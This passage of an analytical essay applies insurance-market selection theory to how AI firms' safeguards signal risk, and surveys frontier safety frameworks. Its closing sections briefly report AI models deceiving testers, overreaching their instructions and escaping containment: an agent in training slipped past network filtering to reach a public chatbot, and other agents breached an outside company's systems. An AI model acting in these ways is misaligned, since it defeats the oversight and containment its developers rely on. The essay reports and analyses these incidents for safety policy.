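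The comparison has to be between drivers who look alike to the insurer, because insurers charge more to groups they recognise as risky, and the higher price may lead those groups to buy less cover. Leaving out a fact the insurer uses can also create false evidence of private information. Robert Puelz and Arthur Snow found signs of adverse selection among the customers of an insurer in Georgia, but Chiappori points out that their analysis omitted past driving records, which insurers use to set prices.

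Chiappori and Salanié largely avoided that problem by studying inexperienced French drivers, who had little driving history to leave out. They also sorted the drivers into many small groups with the same characteristics and checked whether insurance cover and accidents were related within each group. None of their methods detected a relationship.

Chiappori thinks such a null result is more robust than a positive one. A badly specified equation can easily produce a false correlation, but it would hide a real one only if its error ran in the opposite direction and was almost exactly the same size.

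A positive result also has more than one explanation. Drivers might take less care because they have insurance, which economists call moral hazard. Or drivers who must pay the first part of any loss might not report small accidents, which would make fully insured drivers look riskier than they are. One French pricing rule helped separate moral hazard from selection. Young drivers whose parents had good records paid lower premiums, and an accident raised their future premiums by less. Moral hazard should have made them crash more, but they crashed slightly less than other young drivers, perhaps because good drivers tend to have children who drive well.

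The null result for beginners isn't conclusive, even for France. Chiappori, Jullien and colleagues extended the test to more general conditions in *Asymmetric information in insurance* and found a positive correlation in a French dataset.

### Annuities, where the prediction holds

An annuity pays its owner an income for life, so the customers who live longest cost the insurer the most. Finkelstein and Poterba (2004), in *Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets*, examined 42,054 annuities that a large British insurer sold between 1981 and 1998. The insurer set prices by age and sex but not health, so its customers probably knew things about their life expectancy that it didn't.

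Some of these annuities paid the same amount every year, while others started low and rose. A rising annuity is a better deal for someone who expects a long life. Most of the customers had pension savings that the law required them to turn into an annuity. Among these customers, buyers of annuities that rose at a fixed rate were 7 percentage points less likely to die within five years than otherwise similar buyers of annuities that stayed the same. For comparison, men were 4 points more likely to die than women. Customers who chose a ten-year guarantee, which keeps paying the owner's estate after an early death, died sooner than those with no guarantee.

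Yet death rates varied little with the size of the annuity. Among the same customers, a large increase in the initial payment (one standard deviation) went with only a 5% lower death rate. If Finkelstein and Poterba had looked only at how much insurance people bought, as most earlier studies did, they would have found almost no selection. An observer of AI firms might similarly learn more from which risks a firm protects itself against than from how much it spends on protection.

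Moral hazard is a less likely explanation here than in car insurance. People may take better care of themselves because they have an annuity, but in Britain annuities supplied less than a fifth of their owners' income. Preferences are harder to rule out, because someone who chooses a guarantee to provide for a spouse might also happen to have a shorter life expectancy.

Akerlof's account of who enters and leaves a market also has some support. *Adverse selection in the UK annuity market and the 1956 Finance Act* (2018) studies a tax change that made annuities cheaper. Death rates among annuity owners seem to have risen afterwards, as they would if a lower price attracted people who expect shorter lives. The paper adds that the full story is more complicated.

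### Is adverse selection an exaggerated threat?

Siegelman thinks that courts, policymakers and legal scholars worry about adverse selection far more than the evidence warrants. He argues mainly that people can know facts about themselves without knowing their risk. In one survey, 46% of American drivers placed themselves among the safest 20%. He also cites a review of 136 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of statistical formulas. The experts always had at least as much information, but they did better in only 6% of the studies. An insurer with a good formula may therefore predict a customer's accidents better than the customer can.

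He also finds few convincing examples of a "death spiral", in which rising premiums drive out customers until nobody is insured. Economists found no sign of one in the data after New York made health insurers charge everyone in a community the same price, though many people had expected it. Most of the correlation tests he reviews show little or no adverse selection. The clearest exception is a study by Alma Cohen, in which drivers who chose lower deductibles cost their insurer about 20% more in claims than other customers did.

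These are good reasons not to assume adverse selection, but they don't show that it is rare. The five-customer market lost its three safest customers without collapsing, so the absence of death spirals is weak evidence against it. Customers also don't have to calculate their risk. Finkelstein and Poterba note that anything a customer knows and the insurer doesn't will cause the same problem if it is correlated with risk, even if the customer doesn't see the connection. For example, a smoker who buys more life insurance for an unrelated reason is still a bad risk for the insurer.

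Risk and insurance coverage can also appear uncorrelated because two tendencies cancel out. Siegelman himself describes research on long-term care insurance in which high-risk people did buy more cover, but so did cautious people, who were less likely to need it. Cutler, Finkelstein and McGarry report that markets differ substantially in whether higher-risk or lower-risk people have more insurance. An observer therefore needs a reason to think that people who buy more insurance in a particular market are higher-risk or lower-risk.

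### From insurance to safeguards

Insurance moves a loss from the customer to the insurer. A safeguard, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests, makes the loss smaller or less likely. The firms with the most to lose still have the most to gain from it. A firm that bears the whole loss from an accident, and cares only about its expected costs, should buy a safeguard if

efficacy × probability × loss > cost

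where efficacy is the share of the risk that the safeguard removes and probability is the firm's chance of an accident without it. Take a loss of 100, a safeguard that costs 4, and two firms whose chances of an accident are 4% and 12%.

| Share of risk removed | Value to the 4% firm | Value to the 12% firm | Who buys | Final risk of the 4% firm | Final risk of the 12% firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
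| 50% | 2 | 6 | Only the 12% firm | 4% | 6% |
| 75% | 3 | 9 | Only the 12% firm | 4% | 3% |

In both rows, buying the safeguard shows that a firm has the higher underlying risk. With the safeguard in place, that firm is still the riskier one if the safeguard removes half its risk, but it is the safer one if the safeguard removes three quarters. The two firms are equally risky if the safeguard removes two thirds, which lowers the 12% firm's risk to 4%. If it removed less than a third, neither firm would buy it.

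An observer who knows the cost, the loss and the efficacy can infer more than the order of underlying risks. Firms buy the safeguard that halves risk only if their risk starts above 8%, the point where the expected saving (0.5 × 8% × 100 = 4) equals the cost. Buyers therefore end above 4%, while non-buyers are below 8%. Because these ranges overlap, the observer still can't tell whether a particular buyer has more residual risk than a particular non-buyer.

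The price matters as well. If the safeguard that removes three quarters of the risk cost 2.5 instead of 4, both firms would buy it and reduce their risks to 1% and 3%. The riskier firm would again have the higher residual risk, but its purchase would no longer distinguish it from the other firm.

Safeguards differ from insurance in two further ways. An insurer that learns a customer is high-risk can raise the premium, which removes the customer's extra reason to buy. The seller of a safeguard such as a filter may charge every firm the same price, so riskier firms can have more reason to buy even if everyone knows which firms they are. The seller also doesn't lose money when its customers have accidents, unless it has promised to compensate them. The market for safeguards therefore needn't shrink the way an insurance market can.

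Some safety measures do cost risky firms more, as the demanding audit did in the earlier example. The 12% firm wouldn't pay 10 for the safeguard that removes three quarters of its risk, because the safeguard is worth only 9 to it. Whether a measure attracts or deters risky firms depends on whether its value or its cost rises faster with risk.

### Does the rule fit AI firms?

We can infer that a firm has high underlying risk from the protection it buys only if firms know their own risk, bear the loss from an accident, and differ little in other ways.

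AI developers know things about their systems that outsiders don't. OpenAI's staff had seen GPT-6.1 Astra's deceptive behaviour in internal tests before the public heard about it. But a developer still has to turn such results into a probability of harm, and Siegelman expects people to make mistakes at that step. Deployers know how they use a system but may not recognise the risks of that use, as NIST warns. Car insurers can correct for their customers' mistakes about risk with records of millions of contracts. An insurer of AI systems has far fewer past accidents to learn from, and a new model may behave differently from the ones that caused them.

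If firms misjudge their risk, buying a safeguard reveals only what they believe about it. Suppose the 12% firm has tested its system badly and thinks its risk is 5%. It then values a safeguard that removes three quarters of the risk at 3.75, which is below the price of 4, so it doesn't buy. If the 4% firm overestimates its risk at 6%, it values the safeguard at 4.5 and buys. The observer would then see only the safer firm buy the safeguard.

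The second premise fits some AI firms much better than others. A company whose AI agent pays the wrong supplier will probably bear much of the loss, but a developer whose model helps a criminal attack a hospital may bear very little of the harm. Even a developer that is liable for all the harm can't lose more than it owns. If the 12% firm has assets of only 30, the safeguard that removes three quarters of its risk is worth 0.75 × 12% × 30 = 2.7 to it, so it won't buy the safeguard. The premise is therefore weakest for the disasters that would do the most harm to other people.

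*Supply, Demand and Selection in Insurance Markets* (2022) models customers who can both buy insurance and take precautions. Those who find precautions difficult or expensive are the keenest to insure, and once insured they gain less from being careful. An AI firm with generous cover might likewise have less reason to pay for safeguards, unless its insurer requires them or charges less to firms that have them. Buying insurance and paying for safeguards are therefore not interchangeable signs of risk.

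The third premise is the least realistic. The customers in Rothschild and Stiglitz's model differ only in their chance of an accident, while AI firms also differ in size, wealth, customers and care. Suppose an accident would cost the 4% firm 200 because its bank customers would leave. The safeguard that removes three quarters of its risk is then worth 6 to it, so it buys the safeguard. The 12% firm still doesn't buy if it has assets of only 30. The buyer's risk falls to 1% while the other firm's stays at 12%, so in this case the purchase indicates both lower underlying risk and lower residual risk.

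The inference is most reliable for comparing deployers of similar size that use the same model for the same work and pay for the model's mistakes. It is much weaker for comparing developers, partly because careful developers also consider harm to strangers, as in the earlier example of a delayed release.

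## When the most careful firms buy the most protection

Insurance customers differ both in their chance of an accident and in how much they dislike risk. Someone who strongly dislikes risk may buy a lot of insurance and also drive slowly. If enough customers are like that, the people who buy the most insurance will be the safest, a pattern economists call advantageous selection. An observer who expects this pattern among AI firms should treat a visible safety measure as a sign of other precautions that outsiders can't see.

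### Hemenway's argument

David Hemenway's 1990 theory of propitious selection supports Tabarrok's worry about the unbelted taxi driver. The theory assumes four things. First, people differ in how careful they are, and insurers can't see the difference. Second, people who avoid physical danger also avoid financial risk. Third, precautions work, so careful people have fewer accidents. Fourth, careful people want more insurance than careless people do, even though their precautions leave them with less to insure against. If all four hold, and having insurance doesn't make people much more careless, insurance buyers will have fewer accidents than non-buyers.

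Hemenway's *Propitious Selection in Insurance* (1992) supported the second premise with survey evidence. Drivers with liability insurance were less likely than others to drink and drive, and more likely to look after their health. Other researchers have found that smokers and motorcyclists who don't wear helmets are less likely to have medical insurance. These findings show that caution and insurance tend to go together, but whether insured people cost insurers less also depends on the other premises.

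### Why careless customers sometimes buy too

De Meza and Webb (2001), in *Advantageous Selection in Insurance Markets*, built a formal model with two types of customer, timid and bold. Timid customers take precautions and are keen to insure, while bold customers take few precautions and have little interest in insurance. But the timid customers' low accident rate keeps premiums down, and a low enough premium attracts some bold customers as well.

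For example, suppose there are equal numbers of each type. A timid customer has an expected loss of 10 and would pay up to 25 for full cover. A bold customer has an expected loss of 20 and would pay up to 21. Each policy also costs the insurer 3 to administer. If everyone buys the same policy, the break-even premium is the average expected loss of 15 plus 3, or 18, which both types are willing to pay. You then can't tell a customer's type from whether they have insurance. Insuring the bold customers is also wasteful, because each one costs 23 to insure and values the policy at only 21.

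A tax of 9 on each policy would drive the bold customers out, since even a policy priced for timid customers alone would cost 10 + 3 + 9 = 22. If the government then shared the revenue equally among everyone, each person would receive 4.5. A timid customer would pay 22 - 4.5 = 17.5 instead of 18. A bold customer would get 4.5, more than the gain of 3 from buying cheap insurance. Everyone would be better off, and having insurance would now show that a customer was timid. De Meza and Webb prove that a tax can have this effect, provided policies are costly to administer.

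By contrast, a subsidy for AI safety certificates might attract careless firms and make the certificate weaker evidence, as a bigger reward could in the earlier example of the demanding audit.

### Two hidden traits that cancel out

In the United States, long-term care insurance pays for nursing homes and similar care. In *Multiple Dimensions of Private Information*, Finkelstein and McGarry (2006) followed 5,072 Americans, average age 78, from 1995 to 2000. Of these, 11% had this insurance at the start, and 16% entered a nursing home during the five years. A 1995 survey asked them how likely they thought they were to enter a nursing home in that time. Finkelstein and McGarry also used the industry's actuarial model to calculate the risk an insurer would have predicted for each person.

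People knew something about their own risk that the insurers' model did not capture. Among people for whom the model made the same prediction, those who rated their chances of entering a nursing home 10 percentage points higher were about 0.4 points more likely to enter one and 1 point more likely to have insurance. This looks like adverse selection, although some people may have expected to enter a home because they had insurance to pay for it.

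Yet insured people were no more likely than uninsured people to enter a nursing home. They were an estimated 2 percentage points less likely to do so, a difference that could be due to chance. In a group of 1,504 richer and healthier people, whom insurers would probably have accepted, the insured were about 3 percentage points less likely to enter one. The positive correlation test would have found no sign of private information, although people had two kinds of it.

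The second kind concerned caution. People who always wore a seat belt were 5 percentage points more likely to have insurance and 3 points less likely to enter a nursing home. The results were similar for people who had flu shots, cancer screening and other preventive care. These people also broke their hips less often, although none of this care strengthens bones. Finkelstein and McGarry suspect that these people also looked after their health in ways the survey didn't record. An observer who takes a firm's audit as a sign of good safety work elsewhere in the firm makes the same kind of inference.

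The evidence on caution is not very strong, however. When Finkelstein and McGarry controlled for everything on insurers' application forms, the differences linked to preventive care shrank to less than 2 points and were no longer statistically significant. Wealth mattered more for buying insurance. The richest quarter of people were 13 points more likely to have it than the poorest quarter, and 4 points less likely to enter a nursing home. One reason poorer people buy less insurance is that Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, pays for long-term care once they have used up nearly all their savings, so people with few savings gain less from private cover.

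### Safer buyers who are not more cautious

Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, pays only part of many bills, and private "Medigap" policies cover some of the rest. In most states, insurers may sell only ten standard types of policy. When people first become eligible, insurers can't refuse them or charge them more for existing illnesses, so Medigap should especially attract people in poor health.

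But Fang, Keane and Silverman (2008) found in *Sources of Advantageous Selection* that people with Medigap had total medical costs about $4,400 lower than people of the same age and sex in the same state who didn't have it. When they compared people in similar health, those with Medigap had costs about $1,900 higher, perhaps because insurance encourages people to see doctors. Both results make sense if Medigap buyers are healthier to begin with.

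A trait can explain this pattern only if people who have it are both more likely to buy Medigap and healthier. Fang and colleagues measured dislike of risk, the trait in Hemenway's argument, by asking people to choose between hypothetical gambles with their income. People who avoided the gambles bought more Medigap but were not especially healthy, so this trait does not explain the pattern. Cognitive ability and income were the most important traits that met both conditions. Education, expected lifespan and how far ahead people planned their finances also contributed.

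These traits were enough to reverse the relationship between health and insurance. In a sample of 9,973 people, those with $10,000 more in expected medical costs were 4 percentage points less likely to have Medigap. In a sample of 1,659 people with fuller data, Fang and colleagues accounted for all these traits and for how unpredictable each person's costs were. After these adjustments, people with $10,000 more in expected costs were 8 percentage points more likely to have it, though the small sample makes this estimate imprecise. One possible reason cognitive ability matters is that many older people have trouble understanding what Medicare leaves them to pay.

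If AI firms behave like this, adoption is evidence that a firm is competent and has money, but not that it cares about harm. A well-organised deployer may both get a certificate more easily and make fewer mistakes. That would be enough for an insurer that only wants to predict claims, but not for a regulator that wants to know whether the firm would put safety ahead of profit.

Sellers can also make buyers look safe by choosing their customers. Siegelman repeats a rumour that one health insurer gave older people application forms only at a third-floor office with no lift. Fang and colleagues doubt that such tactics explain their result. Insurers could have used facts such as income, education and race to find healthy customers, but controlling for these only reduced the difference in medical costs from about $4,400 to $3,800. An AI auditor that wanted a high pass rate could likewise choose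 safer clients. The firms it certified would then be safer than average even if careful firms were no keener on audits than careless ones.

### The same caution in five markets

Careful customers are good for some insurers and bad for others. *Preference Heterogeneity and Insurance Markets* (Cutler, Finkelstein and McGarry, 2008) used surveys of 11,913 Americans in late middle age and 7,183 older ones to study how having five kinds of insurance relates to smoking, heavy drinking, dangerous jobs, preventive health care and seat belt use. People who took more risks were generally less likely to have each kind of insurance. The table compares people who always wore a seat belt with everyone else.

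| Insurance | How much more likely belt wearers were to have it | What costs the insurer money | Difference for belt wearers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life insurance | 6.3 points | Death within ten years | 4.8 points less likely |
| Annuity | 3.0 points | Survival for seven years | 10.4 points more likely |
| Long-term care | 3.7 points | Entering a nursing home within seven years | 5.3 points less likely |
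| Medigap | 5.8 points | Medical costs not covered by Medicare | $99 lower |
| Private health insurance | 5.8 points | A hospital stay in the previous two years | 2.1 points less likely |

People who wear seat belts tend to live longer, which saves life insurers money but costs annuity providers more. In the last two markets, the five behaviours gave conflicting results. For instance, people who had all the recommended preventive care had about $305 more in costs that Medigap could cover than people who had none.

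A careful AI firm might be expensive for some insurers too. If it investigates every strange output, it will find more incidents than a careless firm. It may claim more often on a policy that pays for investigations, and less often on one that compensates people harmed by its system.

Cutler and colleagues interpret the five behaviours as signs of a general attitude to risk, though they accept that each also reflects other things. Their data support this interpretation only modestly. The people most willing to gamble with their income were about 5 points more likely to smoke than the least willing, but the two groups did not differ significantly in seat belt use. People who are cautious about one thing are evidently not always cautious about another, which weakens Hemenway's second premise.

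There is less evidence about firms. Wang, Huang and Tzeng (2009), in *Empirical Evidence for Advantageous Selection in the Commercial Fire Insurance Market*, surveyed businesses about their insurance, precautions and fires. Businesses with fire insurance took more precautions and had fewer fires than uninsured ones, and businesses that took precautions had fewer fires. This evidence is closer to the AI case than the evidence about seat belts. But if insurers required some of the precautions as a condition of cover, the insured businesses may not have been more careful to begin with.

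### When insurance makes careful buyers careless

Even if careful people take more precautions and want more insurance, the people with the most insurance may not be the safest. *Adverse selection, moral hazard and propitious selection* (De Donder and Hindriks, 2008) shows this with a model in which insurers offer policies, customers choose among them, and each customer then decides how much care to take. The two types of customer face the same possible loss and differ only in how much they dislike risk.

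De Donder and Hindriks assume that, under the same policy, the more risk-averse type takes more care and would pay more for extra cover. Neither assumption is certain to hold. For example, if precautions cost money, a very risk-averse person might prefer to keep the money in case the loss happens anyway. But even if both assumptions hold, the two types choose different policies. The risk-averse type buys more cover, which gives it less reason to be careful, and with full cover neither type takes any precautions.

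Their appendix contains an example that shows how large this effect can be. The possible loss is 1. A customer who makes an effort *e* bears a cost of e² and has a (1 − e)/2 chance of the loss. If the customer treats a loss as *k* times its real size and has insurance for a share *a* of it, the best choice of effort is k(1 − a)/4. This gives

chance of loss = 1/2 − k(1 − a)/8

Suppose k is 1 for a bold customer and 1.2 for a careful one. Without insurance, the bold customer has a 37.5% chance of loss and the careful one has a 35% chance. If insurers charge each type a premium equal to its expected claims, the bold customer buys no insurance, while the careful one insures about 58% of the loss. The careful customer then makes less effort, and their chance of loss rises to about 44%, which is higher than the bold customer's 37.5%.

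Insurers may make the effect stronger. If bold customers want the policy meant for careful ones, insurers have to make that policy less attractive to the bold customers. In the model, insurers add more cover than the careful customers want, at a higher premium, and the careful customers then take even less care.

De Donder and Hindriks show that careful buyers stay safer if each extra unit of cover is worth less to bold customers than the one before. Dislike of risk tends to reduce the value of each extra unit, but moral hazard tends to increase it, because customers who have stopped being careful expect to claim more often. Bold customers have little dislike of risk, so De Donder and Hindriks expect moral hazard often to have the stronger effect. Their work is entirely theoretical, and they accept that adding administrative costs or customers' uncertainty about their own risk might change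 the results.

Insurance should weaken care only slightly when it covers a small part of what the policyholder would lose. People with life insurance still have strong reasons to avoid danger, because a payout doesn't compensate them for dying. Insurance against customers' claims might reduce an AI firm's care more, because much of what the firm stands to lose is money. Audits and filters don't compensate the firm for an accident, so they don't weaken care in this way, although they may make its other precautions less valuable.

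### Why competition can bring careless customers back

Fang and Wu (2016) raise another difficulty in *Multidimensional Private Information, Market Structure and Insurance Markets*. In their model, customers differ in both risk and dislike of risk, and choose whether to buy a single standard policy. If insurers have no administrative costs and compete until they make no profit, buyers always have higher average risk than non-buyers, however strongly caution and safety are correlated.

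If buyers were safer than non-buyers, competition would push the premium down to the buyers' average loss, which would be lower than the non-buyers' average loss. But everyone in the model would pay more than their own expected loss, so some non-buyers would want insurance at that premium, which contradicts the assumption that they chose not to buy it. In the earlier example, a policy bought only by timid customers would cost 10 before administrative costs, and bold customers would pay that because they value it at 21.

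Careful customers can be the only buyers if something keeps the premium far above their expected losses. Administrative costs, which insurers call loading, could do this, but in the example they would have to exceed 11 per policy, more than a timid customer's whole expected loss. British insurers' expenses were 25% of motor premiums and 37% of property premiums between 1985 and 1995, and Fang and Wu note that even costs of this size could be too low. A monopolist or a group of insurers that compete only weakly can also keep the premium high. Even then, safer customers have to be sufficiently more risk-averse than riskier ones, and risk aversion has to affect who buys strongly enough.

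This result seems to conflict with the evidence from Medigap, where many insurers compete and the buyers are healthier. But the law restricts which Medigap policies insurers can offer. Some older people may also be unwilling to pay as much as their expected loss because they don't understand what Medicare leaves out, and the proof assumes nobody makes this mistake.

The argument about competition matters more for AI insurance than for other AI safety measures. The price of an audit, for example, depends mainly on the auditor's work, not on the harm the firm's system is likely to cause. If only careful firms buy audits, their low accident rates don't lower the price, so careless firms have no discount to attract them.

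### Two firms with different levels of care

Care can affect who buys a safeguard even when no insurance is involved. Suppose that two firms have systems with a 10% chance of causing an accident if the firms take no precautions. A careful firm counts the harm from an accident as 100, including harm to other people, while a careless firm counts it as only 30. The careful firm has already halved its risk to 5% by means that outsiders can't see, such as extra testing. Both firms could now buy a visible safeguard that halves whatever risk remains. Its value is

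careful firm: 50% × 5% × 100 = 2.5

careless firm: 50% × 10% × 30 = 1.5

| Price of safeguard | Who buys it | Final risk of careful firm | Final risk of careless firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both firms | 2.5% | 5% |
| 2 | Only the careful firm | 2.5% | 10% |
| 4 | Neither firm | 5% | 10% |

The careful firm is safer at every price, but an observer can identify it only if the price is between 1.5 and 2.5. At a price of 2, buying the safeguard indicates both lower underlying risk and lower residual risk. At a price of 4, the careful firm doesn't buy the safeguard, because its other, unseen precautions have made the safeguard less valuable to it. Without those precautions, the safeguard would have been worth 5 to the firm, and it would have bought it.

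If the careful firm takes even more unseen precautions, buying the safeguard can become a sign of higher risk. Suppose those precautions had already reduced the careful firm's risk to 2%. The safeguard would then be worth only 1 to it but still 1.5 to the careless firm, so at a price of 1.2 only the careless firm would buy. The careless firm would end with a risk of 5%, compared with 2% for the careful firm. The safeguard is worth the same to both firms when unseen precautions have reduced the careful firm's risk to 3%.

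The example assumes that one precaution can partly replace another, but some precautions work only in combination. A monitoring tool, for instance, is of little use if nobody acts on its alerts. If such a tool removed half of the careful firm's 5% risk but only a tenth of the careless firm's 10% risk, it would be worth 2.5 to the first and 0.3 to the second. At any price between these, only the careful firm would buy it. Adoption is therefore better evidence of care when the measure is useful only to firms that already take other precautions.

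### Is care a stable trait of a company?

Hemenway's argument works best if people who are careful in one decision are also careful in the next. This is less likely for a company, because different people may make the two decisions. A driver decides both whether to wear a seat belt and how fast to drive, but an AI developer's compliance department may buy an audit while other managers decide when to launch.

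Staff turnover makes the problem worse, because a certificate is poor evidence about managers who arrived after the firm obtained it. Care is more likely to last if it is written into rules that new managers can't easily change, such as a requirement that the safety team approve every launch. Hiring can also help preserve it, if careful people prefer to work with one another. But the same preference could speed up its decline once several of them have left.

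Competition may especially push firms to cut precautions that outsiders can't see. A firm that needs to save money may lose customers if it gives up a well-known certificate, but it can cut internal testing without outsiders noticing. If the careful firm in the example kept its visible safeguard and dropped its unseen precautions, its risk would rise from 2.5% to 5%, but it would look the same to an observer. Competition can also encourage care, but mainly when a firm's mistakes harm its own customers, who can take their business elsewhere.

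Limited liability can make how careful a firm appears depend on its wealth, much as wealth affected who bought long-term care insurance. The careless firm in the example might count an accident as a loss of only 30 because it has only 30 to lose. If its assets grew to 100, the same owners would find the safeguard worth 5 and would buy it at a price of 2. They might stop paying for it if the firm later lost most of its money.

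A firm's record of precautions is better evidence of lasting care if it covers a change of management and a period when money was short. A new AI company may have been through neither, in which case an observer has to judge its care partly from who can overrule its safety staff and who would pay for an accident.

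## When a precaution shows that the system is dangerous

The careful and careless firms in the last example had equally dangerous systems, so only the difference in care could explain why one bought the safeguard and the other didn't. A real developer may also delay a model because its tests went badly, so the delay is evidence about how dangerous the model is as well as how careful the developer is.

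### Careful and reluctant developers

Suppose a developer scores the hazard, or underlying risk, of each new system from 0 to 10. If the score reaches the developer's threshold, the developer takes a precaution, such as delaying the release. Every score is equally likely, so an observer with no other information expects a hazard of 5. A careful developer has a threshold of 3, and a reluctant one has a threshold of 8.

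The hazard averages 6.5 when the careful developer acts (range 3 to 10) and 9 when the reluctant one does (range 8 to 10).

| Developer | Acts from | Share of systems it acts on | Average hazard when it acts | Average hazard when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3 | 70% | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| Reluctant | 8 | 20% | 9 | 4 |

A precaution is therefore more alarming when the reluctant developer takes it, and inaction is more reassuring from the careful developer. The careful developer's inaction lowers the estimate from 5 to 1.5, while the reluctant developer's inaction lowers it only to 4.

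An observer who sees a precaution but can't tell which kind of developer took it should raise their estimates of both the developer's care and the system's hazard. If half of all developers are careful, they account for 78% of the systems that get a precaution and only 27% of those that don't. Before the precaution takes effect, the systems that get it have an average hazard of 7.1, compared with 3.3 for the rest. If the precaution removes more than about 53% of the hazard, the systems that get it still end up posing less risk to the public, on average, than the ones that don't.

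Evidence that the system is dangerous also weakens the inference that its developer is careful. Suppose outsiders test the system and find a hazard of 9. Both developers would have taken the precaution at that level, so it is no longer evidence of care. If the outsiders find a hazard of 5, only the careful developer would have taken the precaution, so it shows that the developer is careful.

As with safeguards, a precaution reveals only what the developer believes about the hazard, and a bad test can make that belief wrong.

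### Safety frameworks with published thresholds

Observers usually have to guess a developer's threshold, but some developers publish one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches the lower level, High, until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a model that reaches the upper level, Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. Many companies have similar policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists a commitment to halt development if worrying capabilities appear before the right safeguards are ready.

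Under such a rule, a safeguard is strong evidence of a hazard. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might have Critical hacking abilities, and it began to monitor all use of the model with tools, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). An outsider who knew the framework and saw only the extra monitoring could have guessed that the model might be at the Critical level. On 3 September, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

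Anthropic's current documents also link safeguards to capability, but with more room for judgement. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, assesses the risk that its model Claude Mythos Preview will cause serious harm through its own actions. Anthropic rates that risk as very low, but higher than for earlier models. It also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It didn't think these posed significant risks with this model, but wrote that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for much more capable ones.

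The same document shows how a well-behaved model can still pose a high hazard. Anthropic considers Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, meaning the one that most reliably behaves as intended. The risk is higher anyway because the model is better at getting around restrictions and people supervise it less. Anthropic has compared it to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places.

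When a company publishes a threshold for taking a precaution, it shows most of its care by setting that threshold. Taking the precaution later mainly shows that a system has crossed the threshold. But the company still has to choose to follow its own rule. At OpenAI, for example, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, which the company's leaders can approve or reject, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

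Some safeguards apply too widely to reveal much about any one model. OpenAI's new monitoring covers all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that involves tools, for every model at least as capable as its Sol model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any such training run at the frontier continues. If every run has this documentation, an observer can learn about a particular model's risk only when its run stops because the documentation is inadequate.

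A precaution is also weaker evidence of a company's care when the law requires it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the models that fall under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's AI Act. When a company takes a precaution because a law requires it at some level of capability, observers still learn that the system has reached that level, but little about how much the company cares.

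### From GPT-2 to Mythos

In February 2019, OpenAI declined to release the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to write convincing fake news. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, OpenAI began to release larger and larger versions in May and published the full model in November. By then the feared harms hadn't appeared, and similar models were already available.

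An observer who had concluded in February that GPT-2 was very dangerous would have been wrong. The hazard was probably low, so the decision to delay the release reveals more about OpenAI's threshold for taking precautions than about the model. It may also reveal how hard it was to judge the hazard of a new kind of system. The delay couldn't have protected the public for long either. Chip Huyen, an engineer then at Nvidia, thought the gradual release wasn't particularly useful because other people could easily replicate the work.

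Seven years later, on 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available, citing the model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Under a scheme called Project Glasswing, it gave eleven organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, access to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Over 40 others could use the model to secure critical software.

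This time there was more evidence to examine. Mythos Preview had found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. It had also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that an automated testing tool had run five million times. In a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced 181 working attacks, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced two in several hundred attempts.

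The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that had early access to the model, found that it completed 73% of expert-level hacking tasks. No model could complete any of them before April 2025. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* adds that the institute's test systems had almost no defences. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the result to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. The hazard was real, but the tests are better evidence of the danger to poorly defended networks than to well-defended ones.

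Two months after the announcement, Anthropic released Fable, a version of Mythos with guardrails. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* reports that somebody then found a way around the guardrails, and that the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff. To comply, Anthropic had to temporarily switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen uncovered only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a workaround.

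If Anthropic was right about that, its restrictions on Fable are a poor guide to how Fable compares with rival models. A rival with a higher threshold might sell an equally capable model without restrictions. The developer Simon Willison had made a similar point in April, noting that OpenAI's GPT-5.4, already on sale, had a strong reputation for finding security flaws.

### Three decisions at OpenAI, and one at Anthropic

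Between August and October 2026, OpenAI held back its own work three times, and each time it gave a different reason. In August it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It cited Astra's possible hacking ability and a July incident in which OpenAI's agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The largest planned training run stayed on hold after the two weeks ended.

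The September pause followed a containment failure. On 20 September, an agent in training that was supposed to search an offline copy of the web found a gap in the network filtering and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, OpenAI said its argument for the run's safety had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

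News broke on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model from the one in that incident, because of how it behaved. Besides the deception and overreach described earlier, it sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. It had also improved in one way: it was less likely to reduce its effort when a task became difficult. Mint's account suggests that the improvement and the unsafe behaviour are connected, because a more persistent model may also be more willing to go beyond its instructions.

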